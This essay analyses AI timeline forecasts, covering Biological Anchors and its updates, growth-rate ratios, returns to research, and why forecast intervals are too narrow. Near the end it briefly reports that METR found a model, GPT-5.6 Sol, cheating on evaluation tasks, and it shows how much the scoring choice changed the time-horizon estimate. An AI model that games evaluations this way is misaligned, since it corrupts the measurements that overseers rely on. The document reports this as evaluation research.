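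Some of these inputs were wrong within a year. By mid-2023, Epoch AI's estimates of price-performance and of the cost of the largest training run had passed the superforecasters' medians for the end of 2024, even though the superforecasters made their forecasts two years after Cotra. Some of them had used outdated data and so predicted future prices above current ones. Many had estimated the current cost of a training run and multiplied it by a modest factor, which is a poor way to forecast a quantity that grows exponentially.

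Hadshar also ran Cotra's model with values from the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges. The fastest plausible value of every input gave a median of about 2065, still 15 years later than Cotra's result, and the slowest values gave a date after 2100. The comparison is rough, because the question about algorithms covered only ImageNet and only the years to 2030, and the question about prices covered retail prices, which large companies don't pay. The superforecasters themselves gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%.

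### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson extended Biological Anchors in 2023 by letting AI systems speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. An interactive version of the model gave about 2040 for AI that could do all the economic tasks that people did in 2020. John Crox updated that version with newer data in 2025. Astral Codex Ten reports that his recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030, which suggests that better estimates of growth rates were enough to make the forecast date ten years earlier.

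Crox raised the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5x a year to about 12x, using Epoch AI's estimates of 4x to 5x for compute and 3x for algorithms. He also lowered the threshold, based on a new estimate of what AI could already do. The table gives the date of full automation for each combination of growth rate and threshold.

| | Davidson's threshold (10^36 FLOP) | Crox's threshold (2 × 10^32 FLOP) |
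|---|---|---|
| Davidson's growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 | late 2028 |

The new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, while the lower threshold alone moved it to 2032. Together they brought the date forward by less than the sum of their separate effects, because each order of magnitude takes less time when growth is faster. The figure of 2030 is Crox's average after he added a gradual slowdown in growth and considered several scenarios. His central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035.

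The new threshold rests on judgement. Davidson assumed that effective compute must rise by six orders of magnitude to take AI from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them, two to reach 20% and four more to reach 100%. Crox estimated that models from late 2024, at around 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, and counted upwards from there. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible and said the number was hard to ground in data. The six orders are also uncertain, and his conservative scenario uses eight.

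Crox's growth multiples differ from Alexander's. At the 2.5x a year that Crox says earlier forecasters expected, 12 orders of magnitude take 30.2 years, and at the observed 12x they take 11.1. The two accounts' waits differ by less than seven months at the observed pace, but by almost nine years at the expected pace. Crox takes 2.5x from the settings of Davidson's interactive model, while Alexander attributes his 3.6x to both Cotra and Davidson. The size of the older forecasts' error about growth therefore depends on which figure is used as the baseline.

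### Fixed inputs and distributions

Cotra gave the threshold a wide distribution but entered each growth rate as a single path. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, objected that this made the model overconfident. Astral Codex Ten quotes him and suggests that a formal analysis with distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same criticism. It adds that Cotra was too optimistic in assuming that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, because it had recently halved about every 3.5 years. It expects a corrected forecast to be wider and later.

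A reply to that post pointed out that more uncertainty in the inputs also makes very early dates more likely. A simplified version of the model shows the same effect. In it, the distance to the threshold is normally distributed, with a mean of 12 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 4. The growth rate of effective compute is first fixed at 0.56 orders of magnitude a year (3.6x), then given a standard deviation of 40% of that.

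| | Growth rate fixed | Growth rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wait under 11.7 years | 8% | 13% |
| Median wait | 21.6 years | 21.6 years |
| Chance of a wait over 60 years | almost none | 6% |

Making growth uncertain enlarges both tails of the forecast, and the late tail goes from negligible to substantial. Hobbhahn was therefore right that fixed inputs made the forecast too narrow. But the model would still have given only about a one in eight chance of a wait as short as Alexander's observed growth implies. Most of Cotra's error came from the central value for the rate of algorithmic progress, and distributions around the same value would have corrected little of it. Hobbhahn also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though with two more years of data.

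Epoch AI's Direct Approach model puts distributions on its main inputs. It gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a 50% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. The range is lopsided because growth rates are uncertain: the 10% date is four years before the median, and the 90% date is 55 years after it. The model also caps spending as a share of the world economy and limits how far algorithms can improve. In some simulations, growth slows at these limits before reaching the threshold, and in 9% of all simulations transformative AI does not arrive by 2100.

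The model bases its threshold on a scaling law rather than on biology. As a language model's loss falls, its text becomes harder to tell apart from a human expert's. Epoch AI treats AI as transformative when a judge would need to see about a scientific paper's length of text to tell the two apart reliably. Its 80% interval for that length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It then adjusts for human judges being slower than an ideal judge, using a factor with a median of 53. Because someone might automate research without imitating human text this closely, Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper limit and scales it down.

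This threshold is very sensitive to the required text length. An ideal judge learns from each token in proportion to the model's avoidable loss, so text ten times as long can pass only if that loss is ten times smaller. Under Epoch AI's scaling law, with central exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), where C is compute, if developers balance model size and data well. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The interval for the length alone corresponds to a range of more than 13 orders of magnitude in compute, before the later adjustments.

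Epoch AI polled its own staff to set several of the distributions, including those for the length of text and the speed of human judges. The model reflects more of the uncertainty than one with fixed inputs would, but the width of its interval still depends on how well a small group judged quantities that nobody had measured. Epoch AI presents the output as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view.

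### The unknown threshold

Some critics think that better estimates of growth rates can't make this kind of forecast reliable, because nobody knows where the threshold is. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a steady straight line often continues for another year or two, but argues that it is hard to know which abilities a given point on the line corresponds to. A forecaster can project how well a model will predict text, for instance, but developers have to train the model to find out how well it plays chess.

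Uncertainty about the threshold can shift the forecast date by decades. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* puts the range to which Cotra gave non-negligible probability at 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Crossing those 26 orders of magnitude would take 47 years at 3.6x a year and 25 years at 10.7x. Faster growth therefore narrows the range of dates, as long as it continues. It probably can't continue for 25 years, since spending on training would outgrow the economy well before then, so the high thresholds are further away than the formula suggests.

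Evidence about the threshold accumulates as training runs pass the lower candidate values. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms improved 3x a year over the previous five years, that equals 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, almost two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median of 10^31. At 16x a year, it equals 5 × 10^32, about fifty times that median. On the higher estimate, AI has passed the short-horizon median without becoming transformative, which counts against that hypothesis. On the lower estimate, training runs are still too small to test it. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress therefore affects both how much of the distance to the threshold AI has already covered and how fast it covers the rest.

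In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful for setting limits on the date. Those limits also depend on the growth rates. Cotra's model gives a 78% chance of sufficient compute by 2100, but the chance falls to 60% with the superforecasters' median inputs and 31% with their slowest. At the early end, Cotra's 10% point is 2031, later than the dates in Crox's central scenario.

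## Forecasts that depend on the ratio of two growth rates

Some forecasts depend on how two growth rates compare, such as forecasts of when one technology will become cheaper than another, how much AI progress would slow if computing power grew more slowly, or how much progress extra research will bring. Errors in either rate affect the result, and they matter most when the forecaster divides by a small or uncertain number.

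### One trend overtaking another

If a quantity starts behind another but grows faster, the time it needs to catch up is

wait = ln(gap) / (g₁ − g₂)

The gap is the ratio of the two starting levels, and g₁ is the faster growth rate. For a tenfold gap and rates of 0.30 and 0.25 a year, the wait is 2.303/0.05, or 46 years. It becomes 77 years if the faster rate is really 0.28, and 29 years if it is 0.33. The date moves so much because raising the faster rate by a tenth increases the difference between the rates by 60%.

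If each rate has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.13. The corresponding interval for the wait starts at 17 years and has no upper limit, because the quantity that seems to be growing faster may be the slower one. Positively correlated errors reduce the uncertainty in the difference between two rates, although they increase it when a forecaster adds the rates, as for effective compute. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the wait runs from 26 to 180 years.

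Instead of a single date, Farmer and Lafond calculated the chance that solar modules would be cheaper than a rival technology in each future year. Their hypothetical rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and had no cost trend, like coal, whose price has fluctuated about threefold over 150 years without a lasting rise or fall. They assumed that both costs follow random walks with independent shocks. With solar costs falling at a rate of 0.10 a year, the chance after τ years is

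Φ[(0.10τ − ln 3) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error for the two costs combined. The chance reaches 50% after ln 3/0.10, or 11 years. The table applies their formula and solar parameters to two versions of the rival.

| Year | Chance that solar is cheaper, if the rival's cost never changes | Chance that solar is cheaper, if the rival's cost fluctuates as much as solar's |
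|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% | 66% |
| 2045 | 90% | 82% |

The rival's volatility doesn't affect the 50% date, but it makes the other dates much less certain. With the constant rival, the 10% date is six years before the 50% date and the 90% date is 21 years after it. With the volatile rival, the chance does not reach 90% until about 2071. Each percentage is the chance that solar is cheaper in that particular year, so the chance that it has been cheaper at least once by then is higher. The forecasts also leave out the costs of installing solar panels and storing electricity, for which Farmer and Lafond had no consistent records.

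The investment needed to catch up can be even more sensitive than the date. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies a technology's cost by a fixed progress ratio. *Patterns of technological evolution* (Farmer, 2009) shows Duke's estimates, from a 2003 presentation, of the investment a technology would need to match the cost of coal. The middle column of the table shows how much cumulative production must grow to cut costs to a third.

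| Progress ratio | Growth in production for a threefold cost reduction | Investment to match coal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14x | $30 billion |
| 0.80 | 30x | $60 billion |
| 0.85 | 108x | $300 billion |

Two fits to solar data gave progress ratios of 0.74 and 0.83, close to the ends of this range. The progress ratio depends on two growth rates. Farmer shows that if production grows at a rate a and cost falls at a rate b, cost is proportional to production raised to the power −b/a. A small error in either rate changes this exponent, and therefore how many more doublings of production the technology needs to reach a given cost.

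### Time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the growth rate of AI time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, time-horizon growth halves too.

Their argument has four premises:

1. The time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is the level of algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute.
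2. Algorithms improve through experiments. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β, where E is the compute used for experiments, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better.
3. Developers increase training compute and experimental compute at the same rate, h.
4. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates.

By the first premise, the growth rate of the time horizon is

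g_Y = ε(g_C + g_A)

where ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency can grow steadily only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so g_A settles at (λ/β)g_E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it moves halfway to this rate within months. Since training and experimental compute both grow at h, the result is

g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β)h

Because g_Y and h were constant over the period, ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, any future change in h will change g_Y in proportion.

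To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after they adjusted for inefficient combinations of model size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and two families provide little evidence for a general law.

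Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's reported spending plans, under which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Their model projects a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder thresholds are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them must happen after the slowdown. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a threshold that was one year away when the slowdown began takes three years, a delay of two years, while one that was three years away takes nine, a delay of six. Letting ε fall as compute rises lengthens the delays further, so that a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

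The most doubtful premise is that experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this premise rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human researchers and find that halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%, not 50%. But this calculation gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research, which is hard to reconcile with a weight of zero in the main model. It also counts only human staff, whose number grows 1.6x a year. If AI systems do part of the research, the labour supply grows as they improve, and algorithms could keep advancing even when compute growth slows.

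The assumption of constant growth has also become less certain. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. METR's later fit to models since 2024 has time horizons doubling every 89 days, or growing about 17x a year. If time horizons were still proportional to compute, compute for research and training would also have grown about 17x a year, far faster than the 5x a year known for training compute. METR's short window may exaggerate the speed-up, but if it is real, something other than compute probably contributed.

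### Returns to research

The equation for algorithmic progress in that model is a case of the research production function, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity. With I for research input of any kind, it is

growth rate of A = c × I^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. A positive β means new ideas become harder to find.

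When A and I both grow steadily, the left-hand side is constant, so λg_I = βg_A. The return to research is therefore

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If efficiency doubles twice while input doubles once, r is 2.

The value of r determines what happens if AI systems take over all the research. Suppose hardware is fixed, and software that is twice as efficient lets developers run twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

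growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, growth remains exponential.

A forecaster who knows r still doesn't know how quickly growth would accelerate. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the formula reaches infinity after about 20 months. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is again 2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time, and the formula reaches infinity after about seven and a half years from the same six-month start. Physical limits would end the acceleration earlier in both cases, but forecast dates for any very high threshold would still differ by years.

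### Measuring r

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.58 ± 0.5 doublings a year (1.58 doublings is a factor of 3) and research input rises by 1.0 ± 0.3. The central estimate of their ratio, r, is 1.58. Dividing the low end for efficiency by the high end for input gives 1.08/1.3, or about 0.8, and dividing the high end for efficiency by the low end for input gives 2.08/0.7, or about 3. The range therefore includes both software progress that fades (r below 1) and software progress that accelerates without limit (r above 1).

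These are only the extreme combinations. To get a confidence interval for the ratio, a forecaster can use a method by the statistician E. C. Fieller. Let a and b be the two estimates, with standard errors σ_a and σ_b and independent errors. If r is the true ratio, a − rb should be close to zero. Fieller's 95% interval contains every value of r for which

|a − rb| ≤ 1.96 √(σ_a² + r²σ_b²)

If ±0.5 and ±0.3 are standard errors, Fieller's interval for r runs from 0.55 to 4.3. The usual approximation, which puts equal margins on either side of the estimate, gives 0.2 to 2.9. It understates how high r could be because it assumes the error in the denominator is small. If the standard error of input growth were above 0.51, the data would be consistent with no input growth, and Fieller's interval would have no upper limit.

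Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that the estimates can be poor even with long records. They used Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity and research from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew 1.41% a year and research input 5.15%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 0.27. Fitting the production function with random shocks gave 0.245. When they refitted the function to 100 simulated versions of the data, the standard error of r was 17.4. They explain that it should be infinite, because the estimate of β, the denominator of r, can come arbitrarily close to zero.

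Six of those 100 fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Leaving them out reduced the standard error to 0.056, with a median of 0.251. The estimate of r is therefore precise only if the forecaster assumes that research input increases productivity. The data alone support that assumption only weakly, since Erdil and colleagues could not statistically reject a λ of zero.

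Their analysis also explains why steady growth identifies r but not λ or β. If both series are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, doubling λ and β together leaves g_A/g_I unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. In the US record, the two logarithmic series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly values provide only about as much information for estimating the exponents separately as three uncorrelated ones would. A forecaster needs periods when research input grew unusually fast or slowly and progress had time to respond, and more years of steady growth would help little.

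The estimate of r depends on what counts as research input. For chess software, a forecaster could count only the people working on leading programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts small, which makes r look lower. Leaving out a growing input, such as compute for experiments, makes r look higher. Fieller's interval doesn't account for either error, because it takes the definitions of input and output as given.

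### The strength of AI's feedback on research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors estimate whether AI's help with research is already enough for progress to keep accelerating without further growth in human labour or compute. They don't assume that AI does all the research. Their condition is

r × u × v > 1

where u is the increase in the logarithm of research effort per additional ECI point, and v is the number of ECI points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

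They estimate r at 1 by dividing algorithmic progress of 3x a year by growth in research input, which they also put at 3x. The input figure should be an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and AI use, weighted by each one's share of spending, but companies do not publish those shares. They estimate v at 6.5 from a regression of ECI scores on training compute. At that value, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, so growth sustains itself only if AI doubles research effort over those 4.5 points, an increase of about 15% per point.

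They estimate that the actual increase is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is (ln 4)/16, or 0.087, per point. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although it appears to be strengthening.

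That conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess, and input still grows 3x, r is 2.1 and the required increase falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But research also needs compute, so total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity. Cottier and colleagues put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in research, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point, and r would have to exceed 5 for that to be more than the required increase.

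The other inputs are also uncertain. The regression behind v may attribute some algorithmic gains to compute. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the newest models may add more per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is now growing faster than 3x a year, g_A/g_I will understate r until algorithmic progress catches up.

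In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". They are least certain about how AI capabilities affect algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback that is strong enough at first may also weaken. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's training cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and even eliminating its cost would raise efficiency only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work kept producing gains.

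Growth in the wider economy could strengthen the feedback by funding more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a simple simulation. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and 5% of tasks are automated in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough, so the result depends heavily on the assumed pace of automation.

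Feedback below the threshold can still bring forecast dates forward. Let f = r × u × v. A 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another f%, then f²%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − f)%. Growth in research input from other sources therefore produces 1/(1 − f) times as much algorithmic progress as it would without feedback. With the 9% estimate, f is 0.56 and the multiplier is 2.3. With the 3% estimate, f is 0.19 and the multiplier is 1.2. If f rose to 0.8, the multiplier would be 5, although progress still could not accelerate by itself.

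## Why stated intervals are too narrow, and what corrects them

A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The share of outcomes that fall inside a method's intervals is its **coverage**, and a method is overconfident if its coverage is lower than the stated level. A single outcome outside its interval is weak evidence of overconfidence, since one in ten should fall there, so testing a method takes many forecasts.

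### Coverage in forecasting competitions

The M-competition of 1982 compared forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, mostly economic and business data. *Confidence intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) checked the methods' intervals on the same series. About the expected share of the data used to fit the models fell outside the intervals, but a far larger share of later observations did so for most series, methods and lead times.

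Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, measured the shortfall in 111 of the series. He held back the end of each series (the last six values for annual data), fitted a standard smoothing method to the rest, and calculated the spread of the fitting errors at each lead time. He then built intervals on the usual assumption that errors are normally distributed, and counted how many of the held-back values fell inside them.

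| Series | Forecasts | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 series | 1,528 | 72.9% | 79.1% |
| Annual series | 120 | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| Series with fewer than 20 fitted observations | 110 | 51.8% | 57.3% |

If the errors were normally distributed, 72.9% coverage instead of 90% would mean they were about 1.5 times as large as the fit suggested. For the series with fewer than 20 observations, they would be about 2.4 times as large. That second figure is rough because there were only 17 such series, but these short series are the most similar to the data used in AI forecasting. METR's January 2026 trend had 11 state-of-the-art models, and Epoch AI estimated the acceleration of the ECI from 17 models.

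Stated intervals are too narrow partly because forecasters base their width on residuals, the distances between past data and the fitted curve. Fitting keeps these distances small, so they are usually smaller than the errors on new data. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, found that the two differ considerably and by varying amounts, so no single correction factor will suit every series.

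*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes neural networks fitted to a well-known set of airline data. The networks' one-step forecast errors were typically about twice as large as their residuals. The ratio was even higher for the more complicated networks, which had fitted the past better.

### Forecasts ten years ahead

Gardner's annual forecasts reached at most six years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

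Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast gave the number of cities that would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year. Forecasters also seldom stated probabilities, without which coverage can't be calculated. And there was usually no simple forecast, such as an extrapolation of the previous trend, to compare theirs with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy.

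The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a study of political and economic experts, who answered questions with lead times of up to 25 years. But when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and his "long-term" category mostly covered forecasts three to five years ahead. Accuracy declined towards chance over that range, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people cite the study.

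Muehlhauser excluded studies limited to quantities with long time series, so his conclusion does not cover the hindcasts on 53 technologies, which reached 20 years ahead. Those hindcasts are better evidence for trend extrapolation than anything he reviewed, but their squared errors were still twice as large as predicted until Farmer and Lafond fitted a correction. AI forecasts have no comparable record; the Biological Anchors forecast, for instance, is only six years old.

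### A narrow interval from a software fault

Some intervals are too narrow because of calculation errors. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. One of their three methods fitted the scaling law for loss, with exponents α for the number of parameters and β for the amount of training data. Under this law, the best number of parameters grows as C^a, where C is compute and a = β/(α + β). They reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

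In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the law to 4,000 resampled versions of the data. Their 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 50² × 240 = 600,000 training runs.

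The cause was that Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of adding it up, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Resampling is meant to show how much an estimate would change with different data. But the program stopped near its starting values on every resampled dataset, so the estimates hardly differed.

The estimate itself was also wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues put a at 0.513, more than three standard errors from the published value. The original fit implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods Hoffmann's team used and the ratio it chose for Chinchilla. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the part of the loss that depends on data by 13% for a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens.

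Such errors can affect forecast dates. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses central exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the same as the rounded values in the original paper. With those exponents, a tenfold reduction in avoidable loss takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, compared with 5.6 under the corrected exponents. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, the difference is about ten months.

### Choices in measuring time horizons

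A correctly calculated interval can still leave out choices that the researchers made in measuring the data. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting the curve

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β (unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law) determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026 the fit mistakenly included a penalty on high values of β, which made all the curves too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

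In a note written after the correction, METR tested other choices it could reasonably have made differently. Most of its examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon of any model, 11 hours 59 minutes.

The shape of the curve matters because even strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitted curve becomes shallower to allow for these failures. When METR changed all of one model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its recorded performance had improved. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%.

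About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Using only the private tasks reduces the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from RE-Bench, the research-engineering test, whose five tasks are all public. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

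The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the time horizon rose, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. This gave a time horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, although METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

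The table shows how these choices would affect a simple forecast. The forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic scale from GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, through Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, extended to 167 hours.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min | 4.6 months | 17 months |
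| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 5.0 months | 22 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 5.0 months | 23 months |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 5.4 months | 27 months |

A lower estimate for the last model makes the forecast date later, because the forecast starts from a lower level and the fitted line rises more slowly. METR found that noise in task lengths made little difference to the 50% time horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would mainly lower the estimates for the most recent models.

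METR's published intervals come from resampling tasks and often extend a factor of two in each direction. Most of the alternatives fall inside them, so METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. But the alternatives mostly lower the newest models' estimates, so they would not average out as random errors do. The intervals also apply only to the kinds of task METR uses. In another note, METR reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually.

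Three months later, a change in how cheating was scored moved the estimate far outside its interval. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some of its attempts. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

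The first interval excludes both of the other estimates. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every 4.3 months. METR considers none of the three figures robust, so a forecaster who adds only the standard estimate and its interval to a trend leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### Treating the model as known

The usual interval formulas assume that the forecaster knew the right kind of model before looking at the data. In practice, forecasters try several models, keep the one that fits best, and calculate the interval as if they had never considered the others. Chatfield (1995) argues in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* that uncertainty about the model is likely to be more serious than the sources of uncertainty that statisticians usually study.

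Searching for a good fit can make noise look meaningful. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes simulations of 114 ways to build a regression model. The simulated data contained no relationship, so the p-value (the probability of getting at least as good a fit by chance) should have averaged 0.5. Every procedure that selected its variables automatically gave an average p-value below 0.01.

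Draper's main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran ten leading models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and economic growth. Their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario, under which the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel. The spread of those forecasts implies a 90% interval from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

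Using ten models didn't help enough because they all started from the same scenario. One of the other eleven scenarios was much closer to what happened, but relying on the reference scenario in effect gave the closer one a probability of zero. AI forecasts can have the same weakness. For example, Moss's four curves all treat METR's human task times as exact, so comparing the curves gives no information about errors in those times.

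According to Chatfield, a later analysis of the oil forecasts attributed only about 20% of the total variance to uncertainty about the future within a single chosen model. An interval based only on that part is about 45% as wide as it should be (√0.2 ≈ 0.45). If the errors are normally distributed, an interval stated as 95% then covers about 62% of outcomes.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to use hindcast errors instead of residuals. This approach dates from 1971 and was too demanding for the computers of the time, but Chatfield thinks it deserves to be tried again.

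Hindcasting requires a long record, however. With one value a year from 2019 to 2025 and at least three values in each fit, a forecaster gets four hindcasts one year ahead, one four years ahead, and none five years ahead. People forecasting AI therefore have to use errors from forecasts of other technologies and assume that the errors in AI forecasts are similar.

Gardner instead widened his intervals with Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/k² of outcomes lie more than k standard deviations from the mean, for any distribution with a finite variance. A 95% interval then extends √20 ≈ 4.47 standard deviations in each direction, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. Coverage was 95.8% across the 111 series, but only 82.7% for series with fewer than 20 observations.

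Chebyshev intervals can be too wide to be useful, especially for quantities that grow exponentially. If a normal 95% interval extends a factor of 10 in each direction, the Chebyshev interval extends a factor of about 190. Chatfield mentions a proposal to report 50% intervals, which tend to have more accurate coverage. In this example, a normal 50% interval would extend a factor of 2.2 in each direction, but readers would have to remember that half of outcomes should fall outside it.

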